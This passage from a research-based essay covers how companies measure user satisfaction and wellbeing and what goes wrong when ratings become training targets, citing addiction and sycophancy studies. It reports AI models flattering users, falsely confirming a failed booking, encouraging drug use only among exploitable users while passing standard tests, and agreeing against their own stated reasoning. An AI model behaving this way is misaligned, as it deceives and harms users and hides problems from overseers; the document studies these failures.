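In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song treat addiction as a combination of habit formation and self-control problems. Habit formation means that using something today makes people want it more tomorrow, and self-control problems lead them to use it more than they would have chosen in advance. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

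To measure habit, they offered a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. After the payments stopped, use stayed 19 minutes a day lower for three weeks and 12 minutes lower for the next three. To measure self-control, they gave a separately chosen random group a tool for setting daily limits, which in most cases people couldn't override on the spot. Although nobody paid them to use it, 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept those limits through the last weeks of the experiment, and use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, people would give up $4.20 to have the tool for three weeks. Someone who always used these apps as much as they had planned would have no reason to pay for the tool.

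Allcott and colleagues then fitted an economic model to the results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The figure depends on the model's assumptions, and the participants were volunteers in the early months of the pandemic. The surveys also guided people through setting limits, which probably made the tool more effective than it would be in a settings menu.

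Participants in the experiment also predicted their own app use fairly well. Those without the payments or the tool underestimated their future use by only 4%, and those who got the payments correctly predicted that they would keep using the apps less afterward. This knowledge hardly affected their behavior, though. People who learned three weeks ahead that the payments were coming could have made the change easier by cutting back early, but they cut back only about 12% as much as the model predicts for someone who acts on that knowledge.

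None of this means people would be better off without the apps. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, estimates the loss from overuse at about $20 billion a year for American social media users. Estimates of what a single platform is worth to its American users run from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. Overuse also varies widely between people. Self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

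The results are stronger evidence against time spent as a measure of satisfaction than against retention. Someone who spends an hour a day on Instagram and would rather spend 40 minutes will probably open it every day either way. The extra 20 minutes therefore don't inflate retention much, but retention can't be used to detect them either.

### Staying because everyone else does

People may also return to a product because they don't want to be the only one to leave. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with more than 1,000 American college students that used a payment method that rewards people for stating their true price. TikTok users needed an average of $55 to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. The average fell to $39 if the other participating students at their university had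 been asked to deactivate too. Users would pay an average of $24 to have the accounts of all participating students, including their own, deactivated at once.

On average, students needed $55 to leave TikTok on their own but would pay $24 for everyone to leave. The $79 difference is roughly what it costs the average user to be off TikTok while others are on it. For Instagram, they needed $47 to leave on their own and would pay $6 for everyone to leave. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay something for everyone to leave. The most common reason students gave for using the apps was fear of missing out. As a check, the researchers repeated the experiment with navigation apps, and people wanted those to exist.

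The students may not have been typical, since only about half of those who began the surveys agreed to take part in a deactivation study. The researchers told them that the mass deactivation would happen only if two-thirds of students at their university signed up, and in the Instagram survey students put the chance of that at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely valued the platforms' existence even less, so doubt that the deactivation would happen probably didn't cause the result.

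This is a serious problem for the argument from retention because it can happen even when nobody is weak-willed or badly informed. A student can return every day, for good reasons, to an app that leaves them worse off than if it didn't exist. A company can also raise retention by making it more unpleasant to stay away. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) recommends regulating design features that do this. The pressure to return is probably weaker for a chat assistant, which people mostly use alone.

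### Longer visits, then none

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show that a company that sincerely wants to please its users can still misjudge what they want by inferring it from their behavior. They compare such a company to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, though the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

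In their model, each user has an impulsive side, system 1, and a forward-looking side, system 2, whose judgment counts as what the user really wants. If an item appeals to system 1, the user automatically moves on to the next item. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to open the app, taking into account what system 1 is likely to do.

Suppose a viewer wants 10 videos on average, and each is worth 1.5 to them until they have had enough and nothing after that. Whatever else they would have done with the time is worth 1 per video. The 10 videos give a net gain of 10 × 0.5 = 5. If each video has a probability p of triggering the impulse to go on, the viewer will watch p / (1 − p) more videos on average after having had enough, and lose 1 on each. With p at 0.5, that is one extra video on average, so the average visit lasts 11 videos and has a net value of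 4.

Suppose the company raises the average visit to 14 videos. It may have found a better mix, so that the viewer wants 13 videos and the visit is worth 6.5 − 1 = 5.5. Or it may have made the videos more compulsive, so that p is 0.8, the viewer still wants 10 but watches four more, and the visit is worth 5 − 4 = 1. An A/B test that measures visit length gives the same result in both cases. If the company keeps making the videos more compulsive, visits reach 15 videos when p is about 0.83 and are then worth nothing. If p rises further, the viewer stops opening the app, and use drops from 15 videos a visit to none.

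The model gives some support to using retention as a measure. Since the forward-looking side decides whether to open the app, a user who returns must expect the visit to be worth something on balance. But a visit worth 5.5 and one worth 1 both count as a return, so retention would not reveal a drop in value until the user quit. Opening an app can also be impulsive. Over 70% of participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment said they often or always checked their phones immediately after waking up.

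### Enrichment and temptation

A company that accepted all this would still have to decide what to recommend. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give every item two values for each user. Enrichment is what the user really gets out of the item, by their own standards. Temptation is its pull at the moment of choosing. The user picks whichever option has the highest choice score:

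choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, and a low λ means the user mostly follows temptation. The options always include something off the platform. When people rate an item afterward, the same formula applies with a higher λ, because they have had time to reflect. Ratings are therefore better evidence of enrichment than choices are, though temptation can still affect them.

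The table gives invented scores for a user with a λ of 0.25.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long documentary | 9 | 2 | 3.75 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 5 | 5.25 |
| Cat videos | 2 | 9 | 7.25 |
| Off the platform: online gambling | 0 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Off the platform: studying for an exam | 8 | 5 | 5.75 |

If the user would otherwise gamble, recommending the documentary doesn't help, because they gamble anyway. If the science show is recommended instead, they choose it over gambling and get a value of 6. Recommending the cat videos alongside the show lowers this to 2, because the user picks the cat videos. If the user would otherwise study, recommending the cat videos does real harm, but the documentary and the show are both dull enough that the user goes back to studying.

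Anwar and colleagues prove that a company that knows these values, and how likely each outside option is, does best by recommending the item with the highest expected enrichment at each step. That expectation includes what the user gets if they turn the item down. Sleep would count for its own sake, unlike in YouTube's learned ranking function, so the best recommendation for the two-hour viewer at midnight might be something slightly boring.

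In simulations, this rule beat ranking by clicks, by ratings, by temptation alone and by enrichment alone. It also beat ranking by clicks and by ratings in a simulation that combined real film ratings with clicks the researchers generated. Nobody has used the system, and it would need information about how enriching people's alternatives are, which the researchers suggest collecting through short surveys. A larger obstacle is that the company would sometimes have to recommend things in the hope that the user leaves.

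*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2023) models when a company would want to suggest breaks for its own benefit. It treats a user's interest as a resource that viewing uses up and rest restores, and borrows equations that ecologists use for predators and prey. If viewing exhausts interest, use eventually collapses. In the model, the app should answer a share of requests equal to 1 − 2α/β by suggesting a break, or none if that is negative, where α is how fast the habit of using the app fades by itself and β is how strongly good recommendations strengthen it. With α at 0.4 and β at 1, the app should suggest a break for a fifth of requests, which would increase long-run use by about 4%.

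In simulations based on film ratings, personalized breaks raised long-run use by about 6%. A simple rule that suggested a break whenever use passed a well-chosen threshold raised it by 5.7%. Saig and Rosenfeld assume that long-run engagement is closely connected to wellbeing, but their software optimizes only engagement. It would never suggest a break to someone who would use the app less as a result, even if that person was sleeping too little.

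### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

Instead of relying on retention, a company can try to predict long-term satisfaction with a surrogate index, which predicts a late outcome from several early ones. The company uses data on past users to fit a formula that predicts, for example, their satisfaction a year later from their sessions and survey answers in the first two weeks. It then runs a two-week A/B test, applies the formula to everyone in it and compares the two groups' average predictions.

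Suppose each extra session in the first two weeks is associated with a 0.02-point increase in satisfaction a year later, and each extra point on the early survey with a 0.3-point increase. A new feature adds half a session and lowers the survey score by 0.1. The predicted effect on satisfaction a year later is 0.01 − 0.03 = −0.02, so the company should probably drop the feature. If the company had tracked only sessions, and used the same 0.02 per session, it would have predicted an effect of +0.01.

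The estimate is right only if the feature affects the late outcome entirely through the early measures and those measures predict the outcome in the test as they did among past users. Facebook's experiment with quality terms suggests how the first condition can fail. An index based on posts seen in the first month would probably have predicted that dropping the terms would make people more active, because it would not have measured their growing annoyance with clickbait.

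The second condition can fail because early and late measures may have a common cause. At Pinterest, people who went back to a saved Pin sooner were active on more days in the following month. Jiang and colleagues note that this may be because active people go back sooner. If so, a feature that brings people back sooner would be credited with a long-term benefit it doesn't have. Choosing better early measures helps. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop thought that deliberate actions, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, mattered more for long-run retention than quick ones. A company can also run a few tests for a year or more and check whether the index predicted the results. But it must have measured long-term satisfaction for at least some users. If it only has records of who came back, the index will predict retention instead of satisfaction.

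### Asking again later

For a chat assistant, one fairly direct solution is to collect ratings later. Suppose a user asks whether a cheap laptop can run some video-editing software. The assistant confidently says yes, and the user presses thumbs up. A week later the laptop arrives and the software won't start. A reward model trained on the first rating learns to score confident reassurance highly, while one trained on a rating given in hindsight learns to score it low.

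Few users would come back to rate an old answer, so the developer could have a language model write a plausible account of what happened next and ask raters to judge the answer after reading it. This seems most promising where the consequences are easy to foresee, as with the laptop. It is much less reliable for advice about a breakup, where the model would mostly be guessing about the following month. If the model shares the assistant's mistaken belief about the laptop, it will wrongly describe a good outcome.

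Even ratings made with real hindsight can mislead. Someone who follows an assistant's advice to see a doctor about a mole, and learns that the mole is harmless, may feel that the advice wasted a morning. Over many users, such ratings could train the assistant to give too few warnings. To avoid this, raters would have to judge the advice by what anyone could have known at the time, which is harder than saying how things turned out.

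### Alignment myopia

A rating given a week later would catch the laptop case, but not the loss of a skill over a year. Denton and colleagues at Google use the term "alignment myopia" for training assistants on what people prefer in the moment while paying too little attention to later consequences. The problem includes sycophancy, which can comfort users while weakening their self-reflection. They also cite a year-long study of cancer specialists who used AI, in which productivity rose at first but expertise gradually eroded.

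Companies that run recommender systems moved from optimizing for clicks to optimizing for "long-term value", but they mostly measured that value by retention or sustained engagement. These measures can miss problems such as addiction, and optimizing for them can even make such problems worse. Developers of chat assistants could easily repeat this mistake, since they too can count return visits with little effort.

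Denton and colleagues have less to offer as a replacement. They note that diaries and studies that follow people for months are hard to scale up, and that the results usually arrive after developers have built the model. Their paper reviews other people's research, and some of the harms it lists, such as a decline in a society's shared knowledge, are still speculative. The loss of skills seems the easiest to study. A developer could ask people to do a task without the assistant before and after six months of using it, and compare them with people who didn't use it. This test wouldn't rely on anyone's satisfaction.

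Even then, someone would have to decide which skills matter. Denton and colleagues don't want developers to give up immediate usefulness. A person who lets an assistant fill in a tax form may be glad to forget how to do it, but the cancer specialists need their expertise to notice when the AI is wrong.

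## What happens when satisfaction becomes the training target

Developers of chat assistants have plenty of ratings but almost no data on how their users are doing a year later, so they mostly train on the ratings. A high rating is decent evidence that an answer was good if nobody used ratings to choose it. Training favors highly rated answers thousands of times, so the assistant tends to pick up habits that raise ratings without improving its answers.

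The Goodhart effect also occurs when satisfaction is the training target, with ratings as the proxy. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, who work on AI safety, divide the effect into four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. All four can affect satisfaction ratings.

### Four ways for a rating to mislead

Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary noise. Suppose a user's rating of an answer equals the answer's true value to the user plus an error, which might come from the user's mood. The two vary independently around 0, each in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Then:

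expected true value = rating × variance of true value / (variance of true value + variance of error)

An answer that the developer chose because it was rated 4 has an expected true value of 4 × 1 / (1 + 1) = 2, and the other half of the rating is, on average, error. If the errors had a standard deviation of 2, the expected true value would be 0.8.

That is disappointing but fairly harmless, because a higher rating still means a better answer on average. It becomes harmful when the errors have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. If the errors follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled so that their standard deviation is still 1, an answer rated 4 has an expected true value of about 1.3, and an answer rated 8 has one of about 0.5. With bell-curve errors, the answer rated 8 would have an expected true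 value of 4. With heavy tails, a rating that high is mostly due to a rare, large error, so pushing for higher ratings eventually produces worse answers. Chat assistants could plausibly have errors like this if some users give huge ratings to any answer that calls them geniuses.

In extremal Goodhart, the rating tracks value among ordinary answers but not among unusual ones. Kind answers may well be better than harsh ones on the whole, but that pattern need not hold for an answer so kind that it leaves out a mistake in the user's tax return.

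Causal Goodhart occurs when a developer reproduces something that accompanies good answers but doesn't make them good. For example, people often press thumbs up at the end of a conversation that solved their problem, but training an assistant to write cheerful endings won't help it solve more problems.

In adversarial Goodhart, people with a stake in a metric work to raise it. Suppose a call-center agent has 100 customers, 70 of them satisfied, and invites 50 satisfied customers and 5 dissatisfied ones to take a survey. If they all answer, the agent's measured satisfaction rate is 91% instead of 70%. A car salesperson can raise scores by telling buyers that anything below a perfect score counts as a failure. A product team could raise them by showing the rating buttons just after a user types "thank you". Having someone else choose at random whom to survey prevents selective invitations and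 well-timed buttons, but not the salesperson's plea.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

The best-documented failure of this kind involved an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that OpenAI prepared in April 2025. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the clicks are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

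Before launch, the new version did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on things like math, coding and personality. In a small A/B test that followed, users who got the new version seemed to like it. The only warning came from the expert testers who chat with each new version, some of whom said its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, meaning unjustified agreement with or praise of the user, although its own published guidelines discouraged it. The company relied on the users' response and finished releasing the update on April 25.

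Users quickly complained about the flattery. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. OpenAI later wrote that the update also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, and the restoration took about a day.

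*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four employees said that people in the A/B test preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back daily. Retention might have revealed that a product was merely pleasant, but it was higher with the update too. Three employees said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI says its hands-on testing never explicitly flagged sycophancy, so the two accounts differ on how clear the warning was.

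Users in the test liked a version that many people later mocked, which is a little puzzling. One possible reason is that praise loses value when everybody gets it. Someone in a small test who is told their idea is brilliant may believe it, but after the launch people could compare their compliments online.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. As a hypothetical example, suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, and each of three changes favors the flattering answer by 0.08. With any one change, the candid answer still scores higher by 0.12. With all three, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.04, which testing the changes separately would not reveal.

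OpenAI's first public account afterward, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. The company also said it would treat problems with a model's behavior, including its personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned to let volunteers try some versions early. In August 2025, OpenAI said in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* that it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but it gave no details.

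Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI rolled back only to a version from late March, because going back further would have meant losing gains in math, science and coding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to have considered that version too sycophantic as well. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. OpenAI now had better tests for flattery, but it still had a business reason to want the engagement that flattery brings. In October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

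### Love reactions at Meta

Meta has published a more controlled example. Users of its Meta AI assistant can hold down a message to add a heart, or Love reaction, and do so for about 0.1% of messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose this signal partly because it was linked to retention. New users whose share of first-day messages with a heart was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active between days 8 and 14. That would raise a 40% chance of returning to about 42%. The same difference in thumbs-ups was linked to 5% higher odds.

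The team trained a reward model on a million conversations to predict which messages would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the real rate of Love reactions. The team then trained three versions, identical except for the weight on predicted hearts, and gave each at least a million user prompts in an A/B test.

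| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions | Baseline | Up 9.7% | Up 28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers on a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score, which comes from a second reward model trained on expert judgments, fell by about 4% and 16%. The assistant's tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship.

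The "bye" row is a clear case of causal Goodhart. People tend to leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, so messages with "bye" were twice as likely to get one in the training data. The version with the highest weight started saying goodbye for no reason. When a user typed gibberish, it wished them a fantastic day, and it did so again after more gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked only about half as many follow-up questions. Training on satisfaction therefore doesn't always make a product harder to stop using, and here it cut some conversations short.

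Han and colleagues report that hearts rose from 0.1% to 0.128% of messages, but not whether more people came back, which was the reason for choosing hearts. The gain was probably too small to matter. By the team's own estimate, an increase of 0.028 percentage points goes with about 0.02% higher odds of returning. Even that assumes hearts cause people to return, but people who already like the assistant may simply give more hearts and return more often.

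### Training on users who can be manipulated

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments that went further than any company would with real people. The researchers started with a small open model that already had safety training, and used other AI models to play users who gave thumbs up or down. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on the feedback and repeated the process.

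Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. In one setting, users asked for help booking a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users tended to give bad ratings when they heard about the error, and the trained model often told them the booking had gone through. In another, users described an urge to take drugs or steal and gave good ratings to encouragement, and the model learned to encourage them.

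Not every user would realistically reward a model for encouraging drug use, so the researchers also ran the second setting with only 2% of users doing so. The other 98% gave better ratings to sound advice. The model learned to distinguish the two groups using background details in the conversation. It encouraged drug use among the 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It did not differ from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

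Attempts to fix the problem by adding safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved scores on the standard tests. Having another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this stopped the false confirmations, but the model began talking users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. The researchers also had one of the trained models write out its reasoning before answering. The model almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, so a developer shouldn't take a model's talk of wellbeing as evidence that it promotes wellbeing.

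Simulated users may be easier to exploit than real ones, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble. So the experiments show that training on feedback can produce targeted manipulation, but they don't measure how often it happens in real products. But the researchers used a small model and a fairly weak training method, and they expect stronger methods to make the manipulation more effective.

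### What flattery does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide evidence from real people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with them 51% of the time.

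The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot was instructed either to approve or to disapprove of what the person had done. On seven-point scales, people who got the approving chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more, and were about 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. A reward model trained on those ratings would score the approving chatbot's answers higher.

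These effects are large for a single conversation, but the comparison probably exaggerates what ordinary flattery does. The study had no neutral chatbot, because people often took neutral answers as approval, so part of the gap may come from being criticized. Nobody knows who was right in the real conflicts, and some people may have owed no apology. The study measured dependence by asking people what they would do, not by tracking whether they came back.

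In another of the experiments, people who believed that the response came from an AI trusted it less than those who believed it came from a person, but its approval swayed them just as much. A label reminding users that they are talking to software therefore seems unlikely to help.

### How sycophantic current models are

*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) used brief probes, such as a question with a false premise, and found no sycophancy in 22 of 24 combinations of model, probe and prompt. It attributes this to the probes having become too easy to show differences between recent models, so good results on short tests may not mean that developers have mostly solved the problem.

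Models do much worse in longer conversations. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play a user who holds a mistaken belief and keeps arguing for it. Four commercial models endorsed the false claim within five rounds in 25% to 51% of conversations, and within 25 rounds in 65% to 97%. These figures include the few cases in which the model was wrong from the start. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and DeepSeek V4 Pro gave in at the twelfth round. Its written reasoning described agreeing as a lie and planned a correction, but the reply left the correction out. In at least half of the failures where the researchers could examine the reasoning, it still contained the correct answer, so ignorance doesn't explain those failures.

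*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) uses a test closer to ordinary use than a 25-round argument about traffic lights. A simulated user sends five messages about things like work, health or family. Eight current models were sycophantic in 26% (Grok 4.6) to 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of 390 scenarios, and about a third of the failures were severe. Nearly all the failures came after the model's first reply, which helps explain why short tests miss them. The rates are higher than a typical user would see, because the researchers wrote each scenario twice and preferred the version that had made one of the models fail.

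A separate prompt telling the models to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy from 64% to 7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. But the share of conversations in which that model ignored or distorted what the user had said about their feelings rose from 5.5% to 42%. Sycophancy is also a proxy, and a developer who measured nothing else would have counted this as a clear success. A prompt that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth avoided most of that increase, with sycophancy at 25% for the same model. The researchers had tuned that prompt on their own test, so it may do less well elsewhere.

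Sycophancy can affect more than users' feelings. *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear*, a 2026 study of dementia care, scored four models' advice from 0 to 7 as the user pressed harder for approval of a plan that risked deceiving patients. Mistral Large fell from 6.0 to 0.2 and GPT-5 from 7.0 to 4.0. Sycophancy also does not reliably fall with each new release. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), Google's Gemini models averaged sycophancy scores of 1.43 in generation 2.0, 1.83 in 2.5 and 1.48 in 3.0. None of these tests shows how much of the sycophancy comes from training on users' ratings, since companies rarely publish their reward signals.

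### Remedies and their limits

Most developers already combine several signals, which helps when the signals have different errors. If two ratings of an answer have independent errors and average 4, the expected true value rises from 2 to about 2.7. If both contain the same error, it stays at 2. Paid raters and users may both like flattery, so combining their ratings would do little to correct for that bias. Combining signals with fixed weights also lets a high score on one make up for a low score on another. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, which makes helpfulness a kind of guardrail.

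Delayed ratings would catch some of the worst behavior. A user who arrives at the airport without a ticket will not give the false confirmation a good rating. But a user who was talked out of the trip may never learn that the booking tool had failed. Delayed ratings are also scarce, and Anderson and colleagues point out that training drifts toward whatever signal is plentiful. A reward model trained on a thousand instant ratings for every delayed one will mostly predict instant ratings, unless the developer gives the delayed ones more weight.

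A developer can also freeze a survey or test, keep it out of training and use it only to check the result. Pulipaka and colleagues want developers to use their test this way, because a model trained against its automated judge would learn to satisfy the judge. Choosing which version to launch by its score still favors versions that the test overrates. Suppose a developer compares 20 versions, with true quality and survey error each having a standard deviation of 1. On average, the winner will score about 2.6 above the mean, but its true quality will be only about 1.3 above it. This is much weaker optimization than thousands of training steps, and a second survey that plays no part in the choice would reveal the shortfall. Neither survey would be likely to detect harm to a small group.

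Capping the optimization means stopping before the rating gets as high as it can. In the heavy-tailed example, choosing answers rated 4 gives better results than choosing answers rated 8. Meta's team capped its training by trying several weights and by penalizing drift from the original model. The penalty measures how much the model's output changes overall, not how harmful the change is, so a flattering sentence or bad advice to one user in fifty adds little to it. The right stopping point is also hard to find. Meta's researchers noticed the goodbyes by reading conversations, and settled on the lower weight as a healthy balance, although "bye" was still nearly three times as common there as in the baseline. An assistant that agrees with its users slightly too often would be much harder to spot by reading conversations than one that says goodbye in the middle of them.

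## Wellbeing as a target, a guardrail or a monitored figure

Even when developers keep a wellbeing survey out of training, someone has to decide what to do with the results. A product team can treat a wellbeing measure as a target, which it tries to raise; a guardrail, which must not get worse while the team raises something else; or a monitored figure, which is reported without anyone having to act on it. What happens when the measure falls helps show which role it has. If a manager misses a goal, the measure was a target. If a launch stops, it was a guardrail, and if someone just updates a chart, it was only monitored.

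Suppose a video app tests a longer autoplay queue. Viewing time rises by 2%, and users' ratings of whether their time was well spent fall by 0.02 standard deviations. A team that targets the ratings would drop the feature. A team that targets viewing time, with the ratings as a guardrail, would launch it if a fall that large is within the allowed limit. A team that only monitors the ratings would launch it, and the fall would show up months later in a quarterly average, combined with the effects of every other change.

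### What "no worse" means in a test

Ron Kohavi, who led work on online experiments at Microsoft, popularized the term overall evaluation criterion for the measure that decides an A/B test. It can be one number or a weighted sum of several. The company chooses it before the test so that a team can't look through fifty results afterward and pick one that went up. A good criterion responds within the week or two that a test lasts and also predicts the long-term results the company wants. Companies use guardrails alongside it, commonly crashes, loading time and revenue, and could add a wellbeing survey.

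Many teams would apply a guardrail by blocking a launch only if the measure falls by a statistically significant amount. A serious flaw in this rule is that a smaller survey makes it easier to pass. With 1,000 respondents in each group, the rule would block a feature that lowers wellbeing by 0.05 SD only about 20% of the time.

A non-inferiority test requires evidence that any harm from a feature is smaller than a set margin, the largest loss the company will accept. The company launches the feature only if the whole confidence interval for its effect lies above that loss. With a margin of 0.05 SD and 6,400 answers per group, the interval extends about 0.035 SD either side of the estimate, so the estimate has to be better than −0.015 SD. A harmless feature passes about 80% of the time, and one that lowers wellbeing by 0.05 SD passes 2.5% of the time. With 1,000 answers per group, four out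 of five harmless features would fail. This gives the team a reason to survey more people, which the usual rule doesn't.

The margin still allows real losses. A feature that truly costs 0.02 SD would pass this test about 40% of the time.

### Why guardrails miss so much

The number of answers needed follows from a simple rule. If n people in each group answer, the difference between the two averages varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(2/n), in SD units. To detect a true difference d 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate, d has to be about 2.8 times that. Solving for n gives:

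answers per group ≈ 16 / d²

| Change to detect | Answers per group | Users to ask per group if 2% answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 SD | 6,400 | 320,000 |
| 0.01 SD | 160,000 | 8 million |
| 0.001 SD | 16 million | 800 million |

The smallest effect a survey can detect may be 0.05 SD, which is nearly the whole benefit of six weeks away from Facebook in the 2020 trial (0.06 SD). A guardrail with that threshold would reliably stop only a feature that does about as much harm as leaving Facebook does good, and few single features could do that much. Cunningham and colleagues describe a workshop at which two of the platforms had used product satisfaction surveys to judge launches or long-term progress. Participants agreed that most ranking changes affected the answers too little to detect.

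A company can detect smaller changes in use than in surveyed wellbeing, because it records use for everyone. With 10 million users per group, it can detect a change in visits of about 0.0013 SD, roughly a fortieth of the smallest change it could detect with 6,400 survey answers per group. If a feature slightly lowers both visits and wellbeing, the company will see only the lost visits.

Small losses can also add up. Suppose a company launches 100 features in two years, and each lowers wellbeing by 0.001 SD. No practical survey would detect any single loss, but the total is 0.1 SD, slightly more than people gained by leaving Facebook for four weeks in 2018. If the features were as likely to help as to hurt, the effects would mostly cancel. They may not cancel if the company picks features that raise viewing time and people regret some of the added time.

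The total loss is much easier to detect than the loss from each launch. Keeping a holdout group on the old version through all 100 launches would make a loss of 0.1 SD detectable with only about 1,600 answers per group. It wouldn't show which features were responsible, and two years is a long time to keep an old version running. But a company could at least apply its guardrail to the comparison with the holdout group, and agree in advance what it will undo if that group has higher wellbeing.

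Facebook's 2020 note about noisy sentiment measures concerned questions such as whether people felt that Facebook cared about them. The answers had mostly not changed significantly, even after big product changes. Facebook was right that such questions can't settle everyday decisions, but they might still be good enough for a yearly one.

### The "bad for the world" test

In 2020 Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world, and found that users were more likely to call the most-viewed posts bad. According to *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020), a team then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and tested a feed that moved those posts down. People saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often. An internal summary of the test read, "The results were good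 except that it led to a decrease in sessions."

The team then tried a weaker version, which demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. It left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds, but visits and time spent didn't fall, and Facebook approved it.

Here the survey measure was the target and visits were the guardrail. People who advise adding wellbeing guardrails usually assume that growth is the target, but this case suggests that a company can also use growth as a guardrail that limits a project meant to do good. The guardrail on visits worked very well, partly because visits are easy to measure and executives watched them closely.

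Facebook disputed that it put growth first. Its spokesman, Joe Osborne, said the company never changed the feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the reporters' sources had no power over such decisions. Guy Rosen, who ran the division responsible for cleaning up the platform, denied that Facebook had dropped two other projects because use fell. One would have notified people who had interacted with false news, and the other would have demoted posts that attract hateful comments.

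A company can reasonably worry about a fall in visits, because someone who finds the feed dull may move to an app with worse content. But fewer visits may be good for some users, such as the two-hour viewer, and counting visits in an experiment doesn't show which of these has happened. The survey asked about the world rather than the reader's own life, so even the stronger version might not have improved anyone's wellbeing.

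After the November 2020 election, Facebook temporarily gave more weight to its scores for the quality of news publishers, which made mainstream outlets more visible and highly partisan pages less visible. Some employees asked to keep the "nicer news feed". Rosen said the company had never planned to make the changes permanent.

### Time spent, as a goal and as a "milestone"

Lawsuits in the United States have since revealed more of the goals of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In February 2026 Mark Zuckerberg testified in Los Angeles in a case brought by a young woman identified as Kaley, who alleged that Instagram and YouTube were designed to addict children. Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed jurors a 2022 document with "milestones" for average daily use of Instagram to rise from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. In another document, according to KVIA, a Texas television station, Instagram's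 head, Adam Mosseri, described passing TikTok on time spent as a personal "stretch goal". Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) reports that Lanier also brought up goals to increase the time that 10-year-olds spend on Instagram, although the app's minimum age is 13.

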